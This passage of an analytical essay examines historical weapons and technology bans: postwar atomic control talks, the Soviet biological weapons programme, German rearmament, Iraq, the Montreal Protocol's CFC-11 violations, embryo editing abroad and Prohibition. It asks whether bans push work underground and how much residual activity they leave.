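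The consultants also believed that rich uranium deposits were rare enough for one agency to control. By the 1950s, uranium had proved more plentiful, and Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, judges that this made control of the mines unworkable. A forbidden mine would still have been a clear sign of trouble, but the agency would have had many more places to search for one.

The consultants did foresee a third problem. The separation plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but they warned that this was "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges later did the same job with far less space and electricity. A ban becomes harder to enforce as the banned activities become easier to hide. For this reason, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority keep reviewing the line between safe and dangerous activities.

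### Baruch and Gromyko

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he changed their plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946.

He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for countries that broke the treaty, and the permanent members of the Security Council would lose their right to veto that punishment. He also wanted private industry to do the mining and refining, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. That would have weakened the consultants' best idea, because an inspector who found a uranium mine would again have to ask who owned it and where the ore was going.

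The transfer to international control would happen in stages, as the consultants had also proposed. Baruch's plan would begin with a survey of uranium resources, which meant letting foreigners into the Soviet Union, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, put disarmament first. He proposed a convention that would prohibit the production and use of atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months of taking effect. Within six months, each country would pass laws to punish its own violators. A committee would consider how to ensure compliance, and the veto would stay. Goldschmidt, who was at the talks as scientific adviser to the French delegation, describes this in *A forerunner of the NPT?* as the opposite of international inspection, since each government would police itself.

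Gromyko's proposal was essentially the bare ban that the consultants had rejected in March. It was also attractive to the Soviet Union because only the United States had bombs to destroy.

Each plan required the other side to give up its main protection first. The United States was bringing its soldiers home from Europe and counted on the bomb to hold off the Soviet army. The Soviet Union counted on secrecy, because American bombers could not easily attack factories they could not find. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, information about its uranium resources and about the state of its research, and that the United States was asking for both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

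Baruch made the veto his main issue, which was probably a mistake. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and voting rules would make little difference. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement the vote achieved nothing, and Baruch resigned.

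The Soviet position shifted in June 1947, when Gromyko proposed an international commission whose inspectors would visit mines and atomic plants periodically and carry out special investigations when they suspected a violation. Countries would keep their own facilities. The plan combined a ban on weapons with oversight of everything else, whereas the earlier Soviet proposal had been only a ban. The day after Gromyko presented it, Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in France that the chances of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty.

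The Western majority rejected the offer in April 1948, in terms Goldschmidt helped draft. They objected that it provided no effective way to find secret plants, and that the Americans would still have to destroy their bombs before inspections began. Goldschmidt later wondered whether they had missed a unique chance. He did not believe either country would have renounced the bomb in 1948, but he thought serious negotiations might have left the world with two nuclear powers and small arsenals. He also acknowledged that Soviet leaders may have made the offer because they were sure the West would refuse it.

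### Building bombs during the talks

The negotiations did not slow anyone down. In July 1946, while the commission was discussing Baruch's plan, the United States exploded two atomic bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It had about seven bombs at the end of that year, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948.

Less than a week before the vote in December 1946, Soviet scientists started their first reactor, and the diplomats in New York knew nothing about it. The British government secretly decided in January 1947 to make its own nuclear weapons. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners, and the United Nations suspended the talks that November.

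The Soviet and British projects, like the Manhattan Project, broke no treaty, so none of them is an example of a ban driving work underground. Whether the Soviet project could have stayed hidden under a ban depends on the ban's terms. Gromyko's first proposal would have left Soviet territory closed. The consultants' plan would have sent foreign geologists around the country to look for uranium. Stalin would not accept such missions, so we don't know what they would have found.

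American secrecy may have caused some of the secret work abroad. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, says Henry Stimson had argued that hiding scientific knowledge would only encourage the Soviet Union to develop a bomb in secret. The United States went against Stimson's wishes in the summer of 1946 by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which, Wu explains, forbade exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed.

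Goldschmidt thinks this law encouraged other countries to start their own programmes, and he connects it with the British decision. That seems plausible for Britain, which had expected to keep working with the Americans after the war. The law does not explain the Soviet programme, which had begun during the war and already had help from spies.

### Could control have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe find that secrecy damaged the US government's own judgement. From late 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and his colleague James Conant had advised Stimson in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Groves's estimate depended partly on his attempt to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. Because that attempt was secret, few people could check his reasoning, and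 security rules kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from challenging him properly.

Truman believed Groves, so he expected the United States to be the only country with the bomb for decades. That gave him little reason to make concessions to prevent an arms race.

Secrecy confused the military as well. In January 1946 American planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, when the United States had only a handful. Even Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were.

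Zaidi and Dafoe do not think that more openness in Washington would have saved international control. In their view the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes was enough to produce it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and does not seem to have greatly feared an arms race. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it once had, and both governments kept negotiating largely for propaganda.

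Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 or a rough balance of military power between the two countries. They warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Their judgement of Stalin still looks sound, but it concerns one dictator facing a rival who already had the weapon, so applying it to every attempt at a ban would be risky.

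The imbalance between the two countries is a more general obstacle, because it is hard to arrange a fair exchange in stages when one side has bombs and the other has only its secrets. Negotiating before anyone had a bomb would have avoided part of that difficulty. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on international control. Roosevelt mainly came away from their meeting with the idea that Bohr might be a security risk, though Bohr believed he had made an impression.

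## Secret weapons programmes under a treaty ban

In 1946 the Soviet Union proposed outlawing the atomic bomb and leaving each government to police itself. In 1972 it signed a similar treaty against biological weapons, which it violated until the Soviet Union dissolved. This case is the strongest support for the premise that a capable actor will carry on in secret under a ban. But the argument that bans drive development underground also depends on the ban having made a difference, which is much harder to show.

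### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty against them. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its mind in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final wording, removing the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

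The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a scholarly history, Nixon signed it on 10 April 1972 and it took effect in March 1975. The convention made no one responsible for checking compliance. *The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control*, a German article from 2020, points out that nobody could therefore independently confirm that members had dismantled their old programmes. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

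At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo, the party's ruling group, set up and funded an organisation, later called Biopreparat, that looked like a civilian agency for drugs and biotechnology. Until then the Ministry of Defence had done the weapons work in its own establishments. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), Biopreparat's main purpose was to hide that work behind ordinary industry. Civilian projects never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites, some of which were only workshops or garages.

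Estimates of its staff differ. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's second-in-command from 1988 to 1992, told the US Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998) that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities, and that more than 60,000 people worked on biological weapons in all. Davis thinks Biopreparat alone probably employed at least 50,000 at its height, and the Ministry of Defence perhaps another 15,000. Their totals are much closer than their figures for Biopreparat, but this confirms less than it seems to, because Davis was writing after Alibek had testified. By then Alibek had also made a career of warning Americans about biological weapons. If the totals are roughly right, the programme had about half the workforce of the Manhattan Project and lasted some two decades rather than three years.

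The Soviet biological weapons programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention from 1975 until at least March 1992, when Russia has admitted the work was still under way. In September 1992, the American and British governments said it had not stopped.

### How defectors exposed it

Western governments were barely looking. Davis writes that after 1972 they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and transferred or retired the people who understood the subject. An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 made some officials suspicious, but that same year a senior British official called the threat from biological weapons "nebulous".

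In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the whole system. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translated Kremlin papers that show how Soviet officials reacted. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew its wording the next day.

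The American and British ambassadors protested formally on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent President Gorbachev a memo that left out a good deal about the programme. Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to the West. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took talking points to a meeting with his American counterpart that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons". American and British experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious. According to Alibek, the staff had covered up the evidence as best they could. He defected in 1992 and confirmed most of what Pasechnik had said.

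Western leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme, without success. They had the evidence by then, but the treaty gave them no procedure for making the Soviet Union respond to it.

### Why the Soviet Union cheated

The Soviet papers on the original decision are still secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reconstructs the decision largely from interviews with scientists who lacked the clearance to know how it was made, so any account of motive is partly guesswork. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971.

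Its main promoter was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and was alarmed at how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. It had fallen behind partly because the state forbade biologists to teach or practise modern genetics until 1964. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected the field. As the underground argument predicts, some work continued in secret. A few directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretences so that they could keep working, and those geneticists later helped to found some of the country's leading biotechnology institutes. Yet the ban also worked as intended, since most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology in the early 1970s.

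Ovchinnikov seems to have decided that only the armed forces could pay for catching up. Former colleagues say he remarked that nobody would fund ten new drugs but that one weapon would get full support, though Zilinskas notes that the remark may be apocryphal. His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Both men could argue that the Americans were about to build weapons with genetic engineering. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to the Ministry of Defence.

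Many people in the programme believed that the United States was cheating too. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories this in compulsory briefings. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Alibek says in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that he believed in an American programme until he saw the abandoned buildings. He visited Fort Detrick in Maryland in December 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*. A general had warned some of the Soviet visitors that they would lose their jobs if they found no evidence of American cheating.

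It is less clear how far up this belief went. Alibek, quoted in The New York Review of Books' *Science without conscience is the death of the soul*, says he has come to think that the most senior officials must have known the truth. The review's own explanation is that Soviet leaders saw the treaty as a chance for their country to become the only one with biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the American programme had ended, but may not have told the decision-makers. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals get money.

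American officials may have encouraged the mistake. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, the agent sent messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing. The White House found out in early 1971 and had the operation stopped by mid-year, so it overlapped with most of the period in which the Soviet Union was making its decision. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the messages had not affected the decision. He also notes that the Central Committee papers never mention them, but the papers he has date from 1986 to 1992, when officials had little reason to discuss a double agent's reports from 1970.

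### Would the programme have been smaller without the treaty?

The Soviet residual share, r, should compare the actual programme with the one that would have existed without the treaty. The two would probably have been about the same size, so r was probably about 1. A before-and-after comparison puts r above 1, because the programme grew after the ban, but it treats everything that happened after 1972, including the arrival of genetic engineering, as an effect of the treaty.

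Zilinskas lists six reasons for the decision:

- The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme.
- It had a large civilian industry to hide a new one behind.
- Its leading biologists wanted the money.
- Its generals wanted to match any new Western technology.
- They thought the weapons would help in a war with the United States or China.
- They expected to keep the programme secret.

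The first five would have applied with or without a treaty. The last applied because the treaty had no inspectors.

The secrecy began before the ban. The programme dates from about 1928, when international law forbade only the use of biological weapons. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use them if an enemy did so first. Possessing them was legal, but the Kremlin still considered the remark a gross indiscretion.

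The treaty did change how the programme was kept secret. Zilinskas says the biological programme was classified more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. The government could no longer admit that the programme existed, so it gave up any deterrent value the weapons might have had, since a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it. The treaty may also have given Biopreparat more reason to pose as a civilian agency.

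The treaty might have made the programme bigger in two ways. First, a country gains more by cheating when everyone else disarms. This may well have appealed to Moscow, but the United States had disarmed on its own before there was a treaty, so the opportunity would have existed anyway. Second, the treaty may have given Western governments a reason to stop watching. This is plausible, although the end of the American programme would also have left fewer experts to keep watch.

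Alibek says that after the signing, officials debated what to do with the existing programme and decided to expand it. If so, the treaty at least made them consider stopping. But he was in his early twenties at the time and must have heard about the debate later from others.

Insisting on a stricter treaty with inspections would most likely have meant no treaty at all. The Soviet Union had refused in 1946 to let inspectors move freely through its territory, and it was not much more willing in 1972.

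### German rearmament

The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having tanks, submarines, military aircraft or poison gas. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it provided for inspectors, and an Allied control commission worked in Germany until January 1927 and oversaw the destruction of enormous quantities of weapons.

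The German army did some of its forbidden training in the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty and where the commission could not go. It ran a flying school at Lipetsk from 1925 and a tank school near Kazan from 1929. According to Zilinskas, German and Soviet units trained together at Tomka on the Volga and held exercises with chemical weapons. German officers wanted to keep up with the weapons they expected to need again, and the Soviet side wanted German expertise.

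Germany both hid this work and moved it abroad, but the work done abroad was small in scale. In about eight years Lipetsk trained a couple of hundred German airmen, and the tank school trained a few dozen officers. Without the treaty, a country with Germany's industry would surely have had a proper air force in the 1920s.

The secret came out in December 1926, when the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the army's dealings with the Soviet Union and Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, denounced them in the German parliament. The government fell the next day. The Allies nevertheless withdrew their inspectors the following month, and the tank school took its first students more than two years later. In 1927 a Berlin film company went bankrupt, and journalists discovered that the navy had been secretly putting money into it. This led them to other hidden naval projects, but the Allies did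 not bring the inspectors back.

Hitler closed the schools in the Soviet Union in 1933, as he had less need for secrecy. In March 1935 he announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, more than five times the size that the treaty allowed. The secret work had given him trained instructors and tested designs, which sped up the open rearmament that followed. But for well over a decade the ban had kept German forces far smaller than they would otherwise have been. It ended because the German government openly defied it and nobody enforced it.

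### Iraq and the Osirak strike

Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, but may run reactors and enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the sites a country has declared. In the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq worked on enriching uranium for a bomb in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha and elsewhere. The agency got wider powers only after this secret work was discovered.

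Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. The Security Council then gave them the right to go anywhere in the country, and within months they found the enrichment equipment and the plans for a weapon. Iraq had not yet made enough highly enriched uranium of its own for a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had begun a crash effort to make one from reactor fuel that was under international inspection, but the war cut this short.

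Scholars disagree about how far Israel was responsible for Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha and that inspectors were due to monitor. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* argues from new Iraqi sources that Iraq had no secret weapons programme until the attack prompted one. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later the country was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. Saddam Hussein committed to increasing the scientists and money at Tuwaitha tenfold, according to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, and Iraq began work on the weapon itself by 1987.

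Defenders of the attack answer that Saddam already wanted a bomb. In the late 1970s he had said privately that nuclear weapons would help the Arabs fight Israel, and defenders see Osirak as the start of the programme that Braut-Hegghammer dates from 1981. They add that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Sceptics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons plutonium, and that France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had tried.

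The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer says that Iraq meant to learn from Osirak in case it later acquired a better reactor outside inspection. That is not a weapons programme, but it is hardly innocent. The evidence fits a government that wanted the option of building a bomb before the attack and was determined to build one afterwards. The 1991 war makes it very hard to tell whether Iraq would have had a bomb sooner if Israel had done nothing.

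The bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is better evidence about enforcement than about whether bans themselves drive work underground, although people sometimes use it to argue that they do. Iraq had been under the ban for twelve years when aircraft destroyed the reactor, which the ban permitted. A country that obeys a ban can expect others to leave it alone, but Iraq lost a legal reactor on suspicion of what it might do later. The strike gave Iraq an obvious reason to hide its next facility and a stronger motive for wanting a deterrent. If governments enforce a ban by bombing facilities that are open to inspection, other countries will learn to avoid being open.

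Without the treaty, Iraq would probably have wanted a bomb just as much and hidden the work just as carefully, because it was also hiding it from the Israeli air force. It might have found equipment easier to buy, but belonging to the treaty had helped it get foreign reactors and training. On balance, the ban probably slowed the programme somewhat, but this is a guess.

### Secret bombs that broke no treaty

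South Africa decided in the 1970s to build nuclear weapons, and had six by the end of the 1980s. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the bombs were legal, but the government kept them secret because it feared more sanctions and planned to reveal them only in an emergency, to frighten Western governments into coming to its aid. The programme was small, with a few hundred people working on the weapons themselves.

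Outsiders discovered part of South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from both superpowers but went on building bombs for another decade. President F. W. de Klerk then had them dismantled. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993.

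Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty either, and they too did their early weapons work in secret. Iraq's biological weapons programme is a borderline case because Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, and was not fully bound by it until then. Davis reports that the programme began by 1974 at the latest, in great secrecy and inside a supposedly civilian organisation.

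Governments usually hide weapons work to stop enemies from copying it, preparing for it or attacking it. They may also want to avoid sanctions or an argument at home. These reasons also apply to legal weapons, so secrecy under a ban does not show that the ban caused it. A ban adds one more reason, and in the Soviet case it seems to have increased secrecy that already existed.

### What the record leaves out

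Undiscovered programmes cannot be counted, and their absence from the record makes bans look more effective than they are. Small programmes are presumably more likely to go undiscovered. If so, the known cases exaggerate the size of a typical secret programme.

The record also lacks the programmes that a ban prevented, which makes bans look less effective. A government that considered biological weapons in the 1970s and dropped the idea because of the treaty would have left little for historians to find, perhaps a memo or the minutes of one meeting. The great majority of countries in these treaties have never been caught cheating, but this is weak evidence that bans work, since most of them had neither the means nor the desire to build the weapons. The useful comparison would be among countries that had both, though even there it is hard to tell a ban's effect from an independent change of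 mind. Nixon, for example, gave up biological weapons more than two years before there was a treaty to sign.

How these cases became known introduces another bias. Historians know about German training in the Soviet Union in detail because Germany lost the Second World War and the Allies captured its archives. Iraq's nuclear programme came to light after a military defeat, a government preparing to hand over power disclosed South Africa's, and Alibek left a state that had just collapsed. A government that cheats and stays in power can keep much more hidden. When Zilinskas wrote in 2016, Russia's official position was that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive, and the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

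## Bans that held, and bans that moved the work

The Soviet biological weapons programme violated an unusually weak treaty on an unusually large scale. Several other bans have mostly held, including one on weapons that armies had already stockpiled in enormous quantities.

### Chemical weapons and blinding lasers

When the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, Russia and the United States owned nearly all the world's known chemical weapons. On 7 July 2023 a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition, which was the last that any member had declared. According to OPCW (2023), inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. The treaty has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it.

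These figures cover only what governments declared. An AFP report on SpaceWar mentions suspicions that some states keep secret reserves, and at least one member, Syria, is known to have hidden part of its programme. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It then handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it might have more than 100 sites to inspect, far more than Syria had declared.

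Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in September 2017. Six months later, someone used a nerve agent of Soviet design to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies involvement. The United States also accuses Iran and Myanmar of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The ban on chemical weapons has been broken, but apparently on a small scale. If Syria had secretly kept as much as it handed over, the hidden stock would still have been less than 2% of the declared world total. But tonnage is a poor measure of harm, since a few grams are enough for an assassination.

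Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The ban, a protocol to a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, forbids countries to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese state company was already advertising such a weapon at arms fairs that year, and the US Army had a rifle-mounted laser close to production before the Pentagon cancelled it. There have been a few suspected incidents since then, but no army is known to have used such weapons routinely.

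The protocol has no inspectors and does not forbid development or possession, so a government could keep a blinding laser in a laboratory without violating the protocol. Armies may also use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and many do. The case shows that a ban on use can hold without inspections, but it provides very little evidence about whether a ban on research would.

### The Montreal Protocol and CFC-11

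The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the production of ordinary industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Every country has ratified it. Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) estimate that countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

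The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a bad measure of whether the ban is working. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, but in 2026 an unusually powerful polar vortex made it the largest in ten years, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

The worst known violation involved CFC-11, a gas used mainly in making foam. Countries had agreed to stop producing CFCs by 2010 and had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006. Old foam would keep leaking the gas, but less each year, so scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster and faster. Instead, after 2012 it fell about half as fast as before. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000,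 an increase of 25%.

The researchers first looked for innocent explanations. Their simulations suggested that changes in air circulation could account for at most half of the apparent increase in CFC-11 emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. Faster leakage from old foam could have explained the rise only if the leakage rate had doubled in 15 years, which seemed improbable. That left unreported new production. At an observatory in Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 also carried other industrial chemicals typical of eastern Asia.

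Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed down the source with measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. By modelling how wind carried the pollution, they found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40–60% of the global increase. They found no significant rise anywhere else they could check, but large parts of the world have no suitable stations.

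Campaigners and journalists had meanwhile been looking for the users, and in 2018 evidence emerged that 18 Chinese companies were using the gas to make foam, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* China's environment ministry disputed the atmospheric findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties. Its factory inspections found far less of the gas than the measurements implied, according to idw, a German science news service. The authorities nevertheless reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production plants.

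Emissions then fell sharply. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the two global monitoring networks, gives these estimates in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China to 2017) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, judge that the world avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because scientists reported the problem in time and China's government and industry acted. Nobody has identified where the rest of the extra emissions came from. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) says the uncertainties are too large to tell whether all of them have stopped.

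The extra 13,000 tonnes was about 4% of annual CFC-11 emissions at their peak in the late 1980s. This understates the share of production that continued, because much of the gas went into new foam and will leak out over decades. But a tonne of illegal CFC-11 does the same damage to the ozone layer as a legal tonne, so the danger multiplier, m, was 1. The cheating made the ban less effective, but it could not realistically have left the ozone layer worse off than having no ban.

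A legal exemption may now be doing more harm than the cheating did. The protocol lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that emissions from these permitted uses are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) puts the delay at about seven years.

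### Embryo editing moves abroad

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. This was germline editing, which makes changes that a person's descendants can inherit. Chinese guidelines already forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but they carried no serious penalty. He had worked in secret, and a court later found that he had used forged ethics documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison.

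He Jiankui edited human embryos in secret to get around a rule, but he kept the secret only until he had a result to announce, because he wanted credit for it. China made such work a crime in 2021. More than 70 countries prohibit it, and nobody since He has credibly reported the birth of an edited child.

Some companies are looking for a country that would allow trials involving genetically modified embryos. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such trials, so no company can legally run one in the United States. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up with about $30 million, had considered working in places with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Its founder said it would first study whether the technique could be made safe. Another American start-up, Bootstrap Bio, has discussed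 testing in Honduras. A third company originally called itself the Manhattan Project but, unlike the secret wartime program, has told the press about its plans.

These plans may never be carried out, but doctors have already taken a related procedure abroad. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced the birth of a boy from an embryo that combined his mother's nuclear DNA with another woman's egg, to keep him from inheriting his mother's mitochondrial disease. Zhang's team made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico.

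A fertility clinic needs only a small team and some portable equipment, so it is about as easy to move as any scientific work. Fields that depend on large sites, specialised suppliers or hundreds of experts would be much harder to move. Even the embryo-editing companies have mostly looked for places where their work is legal rather than doing it in secret. A country that wants to stop them needs other countries to adopt similar rules.

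### German rockets as a substitute

The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's heavy guns and banned its military aircraft, but did not mention long-range rockets, which hardly anyone took seriously in 1919. Around 1930 the German army's ordnance office began to study them. In 1932 it hired the young engineer Wernher von Braun, and from September 1944 Germany fired his V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, at London, Antwerp and other cities. The usual account is that the treaty's limits on familiar weapons encouraged Germany to invent a worse one.

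The Treaty of Versailles may have helped German rocketry get started, but it does not explain the V-2. Artillery officers led the early research, and a rocket could fly further than any of the guns the treaty denied them. But the army was already training pilots and tank crews in violation of the treaty, so it did not need a loophole. It also kept the rocket work secret even though no rule forbade it. Large-scale funding came only after 1935, when Hitler had openly abandoned the treaty's limits, and the research centre at Peenemünde opened in 1937.

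The V-2 was also a poor replacement for a bomber. It carried about a tonne of explosive, could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city, and used up engineers and materials that Germany badly needed elsewhere. Forcing an opponent onto a worse substitute may be a gain, at least in the short run. But in the longer run, both superpowers built on the V-2 to make nuclear-armed missiles.

The Montreal Protocol's members had a similar problem with substitutes but dealt with it better. Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then with HFCs, which do very little. Some HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members agreed to cut those as well. NOAA reports that this amendment should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100 if countries comply. Because the members kept meeting and could add chemicals to the list of controlled substances, they did not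 have to foresee every substitute at the start.

### Alcohol and the black market

From 1920 to 1933 the US Constitution prohibited making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, though drinking them stayed legal. As *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes, people broke the law openly and on a massive scale, and some of what they drank was adulterated or poisonous.

Americans drank less under Prohibition, especially at first. There were no sales figures for illegal alcohol, so *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, by the economists Miron and Zwiebel, estimates consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. By these estimates, consumption fell at first to about 30% of its previous level, then rose within several years to about 60–70%. It stayed virtually the same just after repeal and took about another decade to return to roughly its old level.

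By these estimates, the residual share, r, began at about 0.3 and rose to about 0.65. For Prohibition to increase total harm, a drink would have had to become more than three times as harmful at first, but only about one and a half times as harmful later.

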